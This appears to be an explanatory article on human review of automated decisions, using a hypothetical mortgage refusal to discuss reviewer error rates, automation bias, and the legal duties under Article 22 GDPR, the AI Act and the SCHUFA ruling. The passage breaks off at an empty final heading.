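# Testing human review of automated decisions, and the legal duty under Article 22 GDPR

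## How a score becomes a decision about a person

Human review of automated decisions means that a person confirms, changes or rejects what software has proposed about someone else, such as whether to grant a loan, stop a benefit or invite a candidate to interview. Banks, public agencies, employers and courts use it. In the European Union, the quality of the review also matters legally, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits, in its Article 22, when an organisation may leave a significant decision about someone entirely to software.

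The software here is a recommendation system, which estimates a probability or score for a case, proposes an outcome, and formally leaves the decision to a person, the reviewer. The review procedure includes the reviewer's instructions, what the screen shows, the time and workload, the authority to disagree, the route for passing hard cases upwards, and the records. Only some procedures catch the software's errors, and the few terms needed to tell which ones do are easiest to explain through a single case.

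### One application, from data to letter

Suppose Ms Novak asks a bank for a mortgage. The bank's software holds five facts about her: the size of the loan relative to the value of the property, her income, her length of employment, her savings relative to the loan, and the monthly instalment. The scorecard in *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (2026), a simulation of mortgage lending, uses the same five. Each fact earns points, up to 300 in total. An applicant needs 200, and Ms Novak gets 182.

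Each score corresponds to an estimated probability of default. In years when the bank lent more freely, one in five borrowers with about 182 points stopped paying, so the software estimates her probability of default at 20%. A threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no. Someone at the bank set it at 10%, which is equivalent to 200 points on this scorecard. Because 20% is above the threshold, the screen shows "refuse". Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, call software that works this way a threshold classifier.

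A loan officer now opens the file. The screen shows the recommendation, the score and the five facts, and the attachments include payslips. Anyone who reads the payslips will notice that the income figure comes from a year in which Ms Novak worked half-time. She has since returned to full-time work and would score 211 with her present salary. An error in the income figure matters a lot because selection in the simulated scorecard depended mainly on income and savings. Length of employment added the same 13 points to almost every applicant's score, so it did little to distinguish between them.

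The officer can confirm the recommended refusal or override it. The letter sent afterwards reads the same however long the officer spent on the file.

### Why some recommendations must be wrong

A default probability of 20% describes a group. Of 100 applicants whose five facts match Ms Novak's, about 80 will repay and 20 will not, and the software cannot tell them apart because its data on them is identical. Refusing all 100 would turn away about 80 people who would have repaid, while approving all 100 would produce about 20 bad loans. More data would split the group into smaller ones, but some error would remain until every probability was 0 or 100%. Real lending models are far from that. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) compares eight standard prediction methods on lending data. The best classified 82.2% of cases correctly and the worst 72.1%.

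Moving the threshold changes which errors the bank makes. Suppose 1,000 people apply: 400 with an estimated default probability of 2%, 200 with 5%, 200 with 8%, 100 with 20% and 100 with 40%. If the estimates are accurate, three possible thresholds give these results.

| Approve below | Approved | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 600 | 18 | 324 |
| 10% | 800 | 34 | 140 |
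| 25% | 900 | 54 | 60 |

Raising the cutoff from 10% to 25% spares 80 people a wrongful refusal but adds 20 bad loans. The bank would make the fewest errors (94) by approving everyone, but it doesn't do so because the two kinds of error cost it different amounts. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) sets the cost of a default in proportion to the customer's credit line. It sets the cost of refusing a good customer at the lost profit, adjusted for what the lender can expect from lending the money to someone else. Without that adjustment, if a default loses nine times what a sound loan earns, the bank breaks even at a default risk of exactly 10%, since 0.10 × 9 = 0.90 × 1.

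A lender that considered only defaults would keep tightening its cut-off. *FedIncome* (2026) makes this point about debt-to-income cut-offs and proposes choosing the most permissive one that keeps the default rate among approved borrowers below a ceiling. With a 5% ceiling, the same rule would select the middle row of the table, where 34 of 800 approved borrowers (4.25%) default. Neither calculation includes the harm a refusal does to Ms Novak.

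Statisticians call the two errors false positives and false negatives, but in lending the meanings of these labels vary. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* treats default as the "positive", so a false positive is a wrongful refusal. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* treats creditworthiness as the positive, so a false positive is a wrongful approval. Where software flags people for something unwelcome, such as a fraud inquiry, the first usage is the natural one. A false positive is then a person wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a person the software should have flagged but did not.

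The bank also learns about wrongful approvals when borrowers miss payments, but it doesn't learn about wrongful refusals, because the people it refused never had a loan to repay. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, describes the same gap in models trained only on approved applicants. Its researchers ran their scorecard on 264 rejected applicants, which can show whether the model agrees with the old refusals but not who would have repaid.

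### What the reviewer can get wrong

Testers must define a wrong recommendation before they can count a reviewer's mistakes. If Ms Novak would have repaid, the refusal was wrong in hindsight, but the officer could not have known that when deciding. The refusal was also wrong under the bank's own rules because it relied on outdated income, and the proof was in the file. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, count unfair outputs as errors as well as inaccurate ones, and add that identifying unfairness first requires choosing a standard of fairness.

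A reviewer can miss a wrong recommendation or change a correct one. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and the false-override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they change. Neither rate means much alone, since an officer who reversed every recommendation would have a perfect detection rate.

The override rate, the share of all reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation, is far easier to collect but much less informative. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, illustrate the problem with ten cases in which the software is right seven times. A reviewer who follows every recommendation makes seven correct decisions, and one who overrides all ten makes three. A reviewer with an override rate of 30% makes ten correct decisions if the three overridden recommendations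 were wrong, but only four if they were right.

A low override rate proves little about whether reviewers are exercising their own judgment. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites this figure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and says it may be a sign that officers trusted the tool, or that they had stopped judging for themselves. Telling which would require knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong and which ones the officers changed.

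Langer, Baum and Schlicker borrow a further distinction from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell an error from a sound output. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the same evidence. Two officers may be equally good at reading payslips, but one may require much stronger proof before overruling the screen.

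Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that a recommendation can change how much evidence people require without changing their accuracy. They gave 290 people puzzles of sixteen words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI system with 70% accuracy, with or without further aids; others could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation; a control group worked unaided. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who saw a recommendation said "yes" on less evidence than the control group. Those who only explored the evidence showed no significant shift, but they took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds a puzzle against 28.9 for those who saw only the recommendation. Greater knowledge of the task made people better at the puzzles but did not protect them from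 the shift. Word puzzles solved by online volunteers are very different from mortgage applications, so the size of the effect probably does not transfer. But in mortgage decisions too, the same overall accuracy can come with a different mix of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, and Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe it as over-reliance on AI outputs. The loan officer who has the payslips open and still confirms the refusal is a clear example. Automation bias is hard to measure because a person who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work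 with AI, describes a method from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues that avoids this problem by counting the cases in which someone first judged correctly and then accepted a wrong output. The person's first judgement must therefore be recorded before the recommendation appears.

Expertise gives reviewers little protection against an AI system's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on a labelling task, in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A bank creates the same condition when it requires officers to justify each override in writing but asks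 for nothing when they agree.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave it this name in 2015, after experiments in which participants were less willing to rely on a statistical model once they had seen it make forecasts, including mistaken ones, even when it had forecast better than a person. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses the finding alongside the older terms of Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

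Reviewers may reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with the United States Military Academy at West Point and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in the public sample and 3.9% at West Point. The rates of algorithm aversion were 45.1% and 44.4%. However, the study coded any rejection of correct advice as aversion, so its figure may include people who did not object to algorithms but were attached to their own answer. The motive makes no difference to the applicant. Accepting wrong advice lowers the detection rate, rejecting correct advice raises the false-override rate, and a procedure that reduces one error can easily increase the other.

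### Where the person stands

So far the officer has had to approve every case, an arrangement usually called human-in-the-loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare this officer to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the officer's click. The bank could instead send all letters at six each evening unless an officer stops one, which is usually called human-on-the-loop. Baum and Laux compare this officer to a switch, because the officer can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The two arrangements are adjacent on the scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, at levels five and six, but if the officer is ill, no letters go out under the first and all of them go out under the second.

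A gate guarantees only that a person is present, since an officer who clicks "approve" without reading still counts as one. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. They also concede that monitoring is difficult, because the monitor must stay vigilant over a process in which they otherwise take no part.

In a third arrangement, the bank lets the software make every decision, and an employee reviews a case only after a complaint. Baum and Laux do not name this arrangement. The closest category in their scheme is asynchronous review, in which someone inspects the logs later and adjusts the system for future cases, whereas a complaints officer reopens one person's case after the decision has taken effect. Review on complaint can correct only errors that somebody notices and wants to contest. Ms Novak may never find out which income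 figure the software used, and hardly anyone complains about getting a loan they should have been refused.

### Testing the procedure as well as the model

A test of the model compares its recommendations with what later happened, or with some other known right answer. It covers only the steps up to the recommendation on the officer's screen, whereas a test of the procedure also has to cover the decision in the letter and examine suitability and side effects.

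The procedure is suitable if it achieves its purpose, which is chiefly to correct wrong or unfair outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, a person can take over when the system fails. At the next, the person can spot the system's errors and decide whether to override it. At the highest, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. For the bank, the minimum comparison is between the officers' final decisions and what the software alone would have decided on the same applications.

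*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist that covers whether the officer has been trained and knows about automation bias, and whether there is a way to stop the system. Or researchers can test whether reviewers detect bad outputs and override them accurately. A checklist takes few resources, but a procedure can pass it even if reviewers catch no errors. An experiment measures reviewers' performance directly, but it takes specialist skill and its result may not hold in another office. EDPS (2026), which is itself a checklist, also stresses that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. A good result therefore applies only to the procedure that was tested, and a new screen or a doubled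 caseload is a reason to test again.

Side effects are unintended results, such as new errors, unequal treatment, delay and blurred responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracy and bias, and that a poor design makes people responsible for preventing harm they have no power to prevent. When they applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between them. The EDPS adds that organisations may neglect to test the software properly because they expect a person to catch its errors, and may then blame that person for any they miss.

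The same procedure can do well on suitability and badly on side effects. Suppose the bank's officers correct most of the outdated income figures, but only because applicants call to ask about their files. The bank would wrongly refuse fewer people, but those it still wrongly refused would be the ones who did not call.

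## What Article 22 GDPR requires of the human reviewer

If software refuses Ms Novak's mortgage without an officer's involvement, the bank has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. If an officer properly weighs the file before the refusal, only the rest of the GDPR applies. Much of the demand for human review comes from this difference. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) quotes all four paragraphs of Article 22 and repeats another lawyer's comparison of the article to Swiss cheese, because its exceptions are so large.

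### The four paragraphs

Paragraph 1 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A forecast of next year's default rate is not a decision about anyone, so the article does not stop the bank from automating it. Cancelling a contract or stopping a benefit has legal effects. Refusing Ms Novak a mortgage does not change her legal position, but it may determine where she lives. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what the article covers. Using the same score to choose which brochure to send Ms Novak would normally be too trivial for the article to apply.

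Article 22 mentions profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, but Lazcoz and de Hert explain that it covers fully automated decisions with or without a profile, and that a profile which only supports a human decision-maker falls outside it. A speed camera system that issues fines by itself, for example, makes decisions without profiling anyone.

Paragraph 2 permits solely automated decisions if the controller needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A bank would naturally rely on the contract exception, but it would have to show that the automated decision is "necessary". Bank officers refused mortgages by hand for decades, so it is hard to argue that only software can do it. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities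 that advised on EU law until 2018, held that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. But it accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might have no practical alternative to an automated first sift.

Consent must be freely given. If the bank offers no other way to apply for a mortgage, it is hard to call Ms Novak's agreement to an automated decision free. A law that authorises such a decision must also contain suitable safeguards, but Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR does not specify them, and national legislatures have chosen different ones.

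Article 22(3) requires a controller that relies on contract or consent to give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms it used to manage its riders. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, the authority found, among other violations, that Foodinho relied on contractual necessity without putting the required safeguards in place. Because the fine covered several violations, it can't be used to estimate the penalty for lacking a human reviewer alone.

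Paragraph 4 sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use such data only if the person explicitly consents to that use or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Contractual necessity is not enough. The rule could easily affect the bank, because a payslip may list union dues, and software that reads payslips to update an income figure may pick them up.

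### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

The French data protection act of January 1978 already contained two versions of the rule. Courts could not base a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality, even alongside other evidence. Public authorities and private companies could use such processing as long as it was not the sole basis for a decision. Article 22 keeps the second, more lenient version by using the word "solely".

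Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended that rule across the EU. It covered only processing intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work, and it had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The only safeguard it named was letting people put their point of view. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, added the right to human intervention, the consent exception and the rule on sensitive data. Human review after a decision is therefore a newer idea than human involvement before it.

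Lazcoz and de Hert wrote in 2022 that the 1995 rule was poorly understood, easy to evade and rarely enforced, and that Article 22 had the same problems. They find two reasons for requiring human involvement in automated decisions in the Commission's preparatory work for the directive: people should be able to contest decisions about them, and controllers should remain responsible for what their machines do. They consider responsibility more important. Neither reason implies a standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch.

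### A ban or a right to object

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the "right" in paragraph 1 protects people only if they invoke it. With a threshold of 10%, the bank in the earlier example refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants. If Article 22 is a ban, the bank may not send any of those refusals based solely on the software's output unless an exception applies. If it is a right to object, the bank may send all 200 and reconsider only the cases of those who object, which would be ten people if one in twenty did so.

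The argument for reading Article 22 as a right to object, rather than a ban, starts with its wording. The article grants a "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, in a section headed "Right to object and automated individual decision-making". EU legislators also used explicit wording for bans elsewhere. Article 9 says that processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited", and a 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement also uses the word "prohibited" for automated decisions. Luca Tosoni defended this reading in a 2021 article.

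The case for a ban rests on how the paragraphs fit together. If people always had to object to obtain human involvement, the contract and consent exceptions would change very little, because paragraph 3 lets people obtain it even where those exceptions apply. Consent would also be an odd exception to a right that anyone can choose not to use. And people who don't know that software decided their case are unlikely to object.

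The Working Party read Article 22 as a ban. Lazcoz and de Hert report that most legal scholars and district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam agreed. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this reading in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. The bank must therefore comply whether or not anyone complains.

### Before the decision or after it

A person can take part before the decision or review it afterwards on request, and the legal consequences differ. Lazcoz and de Hert call the first role "human in the loop" and the second "human out of the loop". The table compares the two for Ms Novak's bank.

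| | Officer decides with the help of the score | Software decides under the contract or consent exception |
|---|---|---|
| Does Article 22 apply? | No, if the officer's involvement is meaningful | Yes |
| Whose case does an officer review? | Every applicant's | Only that of applicants who ask |
| What can the officer consider? | The bank's file | The file and the applicant's own account |
| What can a refused applicant demand under Article 22? | Nothing | Human intervention, a chance to put her view, and a way to contest the refusal |

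As the last row shows, Ms Novak oddly has fewer rights under Article 22 if an officer refuses her than if the software does. If an officer refuses her, she can still use her general rights under the GDPR, including the right to see her data and have the outdated income figure corrected, but Article 22 gives her no right to a fresh decision. She may not know which column applies to her. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the human in the loop can be invisible, because no individual right entitles people to learn about that person's role.

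Which arrangement corrects more errors depends on how often wrongly refused applicants ask for a review and how often officers who read every file beforehand catch an error. A bank can measure both rates. Suppose 20 of the 200 refusals rest on an outdated income figure. If one in twenty refused applicants asks for a review, the officer will on average see one of those 20 cases, and will probably correct it because the applicant can point to the mistake. Officers who read all 200 files beforehand do better if they catch more than one of the 20 (above 5%). If people with outdated figures are more likely to complain, and a quarter of them ask for a review, those officers have to catch more than five.

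### Token review

Controllers have a strong incentive to get a person to approve automated decisions but give that person little to do. A bank officer who spends 15 minutes reading each of 200 refusals needs 50 hours, while one who clicks "confirm" every 15 seconds finishes in 50 minutes. Both leave a record in which an officer approved every refusal. If the quick clicks counted as human involvement, the bank would not need one of Article 22's exceptions, have to offer applicants human review on request, or face the extra limits on sensitive data in paragraph 4.

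The Working Party tried to close this loophole in guidelines it adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. It said a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's output without actual influence on the result. Oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. For reviews on request, the Working Party also expected a thorough assessment that includes any new information from the person affected.

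If Ms Novak's officer needs a manager's signature for every override and the manager never signs, the officer has no real authority. An officer who has never learned to read a payslip lacks competence. If the screen shows the score and the five facts but not the payslips, even a careful officer cannot consider all the relevant data. The Working Party did not set a minimum time for a review, but nobody can compare three payslips with an income figure in 15 seconds.

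These tests cover the reviewer's position and conduct but don't measure how many errors the reviewer detects, so officers could pass them and still miss most of the outdated figures. An occasional override doesn't prove that the review is effective either, as the example of VioGén showed. A regulator can use the Working Party's tests to reject an obviously empty procedure, but they are much less useful for comparing two plausible ones.

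The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in May 2018, endorsed the guidelines at its first meeting. In 2022, Lazcoz and de Hert still treated the 2018 version as the standard. They wrote that courts had accepted it but that "meaningful" remained hard to define. The Dutch data protection authority has since published its own guidance on designing human reviews.

Lazcoz and de Hert would put less weight on individual rights and more on the controller's duty to show that it complies. Their main tool is the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that Article 35 of the GDPR requires for certain kinds of processing. These include extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. Unlike Article 22, Article 35 does not use the word "solely", so the bank may have to carry out an assessment even when an officer decides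 every case. The Working Party also told controllers to record in the assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

This moves the burden of proof from Ms Novak to the bank, which has the files and logs that she lacks. It also gives test results a legal use, since a measured detection rate is better evidence of meaningful review than a job description. The drawback is that the controller writes its own assessment. Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge that such assessments have limitations and want controllers to keep evaluating human intervention for as long as the system is in use.

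Some newer legislation avoids the incentive. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) describes the EU's Platform Work Directive as providing for human review of decisions that automated systems take or support. Because the duty also covers supported decisions, a platform cannot escape it by having a manager approve them first.

### Oversight under the AI Act

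The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but adding a reviewer does not exempt a system from its rules. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

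Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A bank's scoring software would usually be covered if it counts as an AI system, which a simple table of points may not. Annex I concerns AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Neither set of obligations applies yet. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a package of amendments to the AI Act. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Article 22 already applies and will continue to apply alongside Article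 14.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 sets a higher aim than just having a person present. But like the Working Party's tests, Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank that uses credit scoring could in principle comply with Article 14 by having officers monitor the system and intervene when something looks wrong.

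### Monitoring or approving every case

Baum and Laux prefer a good monitor to a perfunctory approver, and the reason is easiest to see when time is short. Suppose the bank has 1,000 minutes to review its 200 refusals, of which 20 rest on outdated income. An officer who must approve all of them has five minutes for each and might catch six of the 20 errors. A monitor could instead stop 40 refusals in which recent salary payments don't match the income figure, and spend 25 minutes on each. If those files contain 12 of the errors and the monitor catches ten, monitoring corrects four more errors in the same time.

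The result depends almost entirely on how the monitor selects the files. Forty files drawn at random would contain only four of the 20 errors on average, so even a perfect monitor would correct fewer errors than the hurried approver. A warning signal based on salary payments also misses other kinds of mistake, such as a wrong property value, and the monitor still has to stay vigilant.

Another objection concerns who bears the remaining errors. In the favourable example, eight people with outdated figures receive a refusal that nobody has read. The approving officer misses 14 of the 20, but all 20 had some chance of a correction. Counting errors can't show whether it is fairer to give everyone the same small chance or to leave fewer errors overall.

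Article 22 favours the approver for a different reason. The 160 refusals that the monitor lets through are solely automated decisions, so the bank needs an exception for them and must offer the safeguards that go with it. A bank that switches from hurried approval to good monitoring could correct more errors and still have more legal duties. It might combine the two methods by having officers briefly check every refusal and examine the suspicious ones closely, but the brief check would still have to be meaningful.

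### The proposal to rewrite the article

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that it presented as simplification. The British Parliament had already voted to replace the article in UK law. The Commission's wording would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision may be solely automated "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes this wording.

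An addition to the contract exception matters more than that change of form. The Commission wanted necessity to be judged "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". An accompanying recital explained that the possibility of a human decision should not prevent a controller from automating, and that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. The Working Party's approach requires the bank to explain why its officers could not do the job, whereas the Commission's would mainly require it to compare one piece of software with another.

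EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. EDRi's policy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), argued in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it.

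The objection is strongest where officers now review files properly, because the bank could stop paying them to do so. Where officers merely click to confirm the automated result, applicants would lose little. They might even gain, because the Commission's proposal did not replace paragraph 3. A refused applicant could then ask for a human review that Article 22 does not give her today, though only those who asked would benefit.

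The member states were reluctant to change the article. Cyprus, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2026, removed the Commission's changes to Article 22 from its draft of 20 February, and EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, Cyprus restored a milder amendment. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps both the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the ban with limited exceptions. The wording of all three exceptions is unchanged, but the recital still says that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it instead.

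Moving the looser test from the article to a recital weakens it. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a judge could still read "necessary" strictly. But a bank could cite the recital against the argument that its officers could have made the decision themselves. Another presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), shows that the amendment and the recital were unchanged in June.

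Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's 179-page negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Published summaries do not make clear what the mandate does to Article 22. The summary by the technology lawyers' society SCL (2026) covers the definition of personal data, scientific research, breach notifications and cookies, but mentions no change to automated decisions. This is consistent with the Article 22 text having barely changed since June, but other parts of the package did change in that time. In June the presidency had left out a proposed article on using personal data for AI, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the October mandate contains one. The June wording on Article 22 is therefore only a guide to the Council's position.

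Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, and Rijo reported on 25 October that it had none. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees appeared in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the joint draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. But members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the whole package, and the political groups are divided. The Paypers, relying on the privacy organisation noyb, describes most of the centre-right European People's Party as inclined to loosen the rules, the centre-left as defending the current ones, and far-right groups as increasingly opposed to the proposals. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect, the bank has to follow the current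 Article 22.

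## The SCHUFA ruling: when a recommendation counts as the decision

Ms Novak's bank calculated her score itself, but many lenders buy scores from a credit agency. If such a lender refuses her, it is unclear whether the lender or the agency made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held on 7 December 2023 that the agency may have made a decision merely by calculating the score.

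### One refusal, two companies

The German agency SCHUFA provides banks, landlords and other businesses with information on consumers' creditworthiness. It estimates how likely a person is to pay by comparing their data with those of people who had similar profiles in the past. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA about a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, and asked it to erase some entries she considered incorrect.

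SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined in general terms how it calculates scores. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, make the decisions about contracts. A lender can reply in turn that the score came from SCHUFA. The Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig, in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), says that for decades people who had been refused a loan, a phone contract or a flat went back and forth between SCHUFA and whoever had refused them.

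OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

The CJEU first considered whether a score can be a "decision" under Article 22. The GDPR does not define the term, but under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and the CJEU read the term broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The CJEU also found that the requirement of solely automated processing was met, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling.

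The requirement of a significant effect was harder to meet, since a score affects nobody until someone acts on it. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse applicants "in almost all cases". A lender that behaves like this "draws strongly" on the score, so the score significantly affects the applicant, and calculating it is itself a decision.

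The judges then considered the alternative reading, in which the agency only prepares the decision and the bank makes it. The agency would escape Article 22 even though its software had largely determined the outcome. OQ also could not have demanded "meaningful information about the logic involved" from SCHUFA, because Article 15(1)(h) guarantees it only where there is an automated decision. She might have had that right against the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have the information. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would use it to circumvent Article 22.

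An agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

Calling an output a recommendation therefore does not determine its legal status. A score of 182 may be a decision if the agency sends it to a bank that refuses nearly everyone below 200, but only information if the bank's officers often lend to people with such scores. This is awkward for the agency, because its duties depend on the review procedures of banks it does not control.

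The test also differs from the Working Party's, which looked mainly at the reviewer's authority, competence and conduct. "Draws strongly" concerns how closely the lender's action follows the score. For example, an officer could read every file carefully and still refuse almost everyone with a low score.

The case involved two separate companies, but its reasoning may reach further. On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. The argument is weaker when a bank runs its own software, because the bank has the information an applicant needs and cannot blame anyone else for the refusal. If its officers simply follow the output, the Working Party's rule against token review already covers them.

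### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU did not set a percentage. The phrase "in almost all cases" described what the Wiesbaden court had found, so it is unclear whether a bank that refuses 70% of applicants with low scores draws strongly on those scores. The CJEU also referred to a score that plays "a determining role", which sounds stricter than "draws strongly".

A high refusal rate is also poor evidence by itself. People with low scores often have low incomes or missed payments, and a careful officer might refuse them without seeing the score. An investigator can separate the influence of the score from that of the applicant's finances by comparing applicants just below a score threshold with applicants just above it. Suppose three banks buy the same score, and an investigator believes each uses a threshold of 200. At each bank, the investigator finds 200 applicants on either side of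 the threshold with similar incomes, savings and loan sizes.

| | Refused with 195–199 points | Refused with 200–204 points | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 184 (92%) | 30 (15%) | 77 |
| Bank B | 52 (26%) | 44 (22%) | 4 |
| Bank C | 184 (92%) | 180 (90%) | 2 |

At Bank A, the refusal rate differs about sixfold between applicants whose scores are only a few points apart and who are otherwise much alike, which is strong evidence that officers rely on the score. Bank B's difference could easily be due to chance, which can produce gaps of up to about eight percentage points in groups of this size. Bank C refuses as many low scorers as Bank A, but it also refuses nearly everyone just above 200. Its officers may be ignoring the score, or its real cut-off may be 230, so the investigator has to find the cut-off before drawing a conclusion.

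The comparison has other weaknesses. If a bank relies heavily on the score but has no cut-off, refusals would rise gradually as scores fall, and no jump would appear. A second rule that starts at the same score, such as a demand for a guarantor below 200, might also cause a jump.

A jump also doesn't show whether the officers catch errors. The 16 people below the threshold to whom Bank A lent may have been exactly the 16 whose scores rested on outdated data. In that case its officers would have detected every error, and the bank would still draw strongly on the score. A regulator deciding whether Article 22 applies and a bank testing whether its review works therefore need different measurements, though they can take both from the same files.

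### What an explanation has to contain

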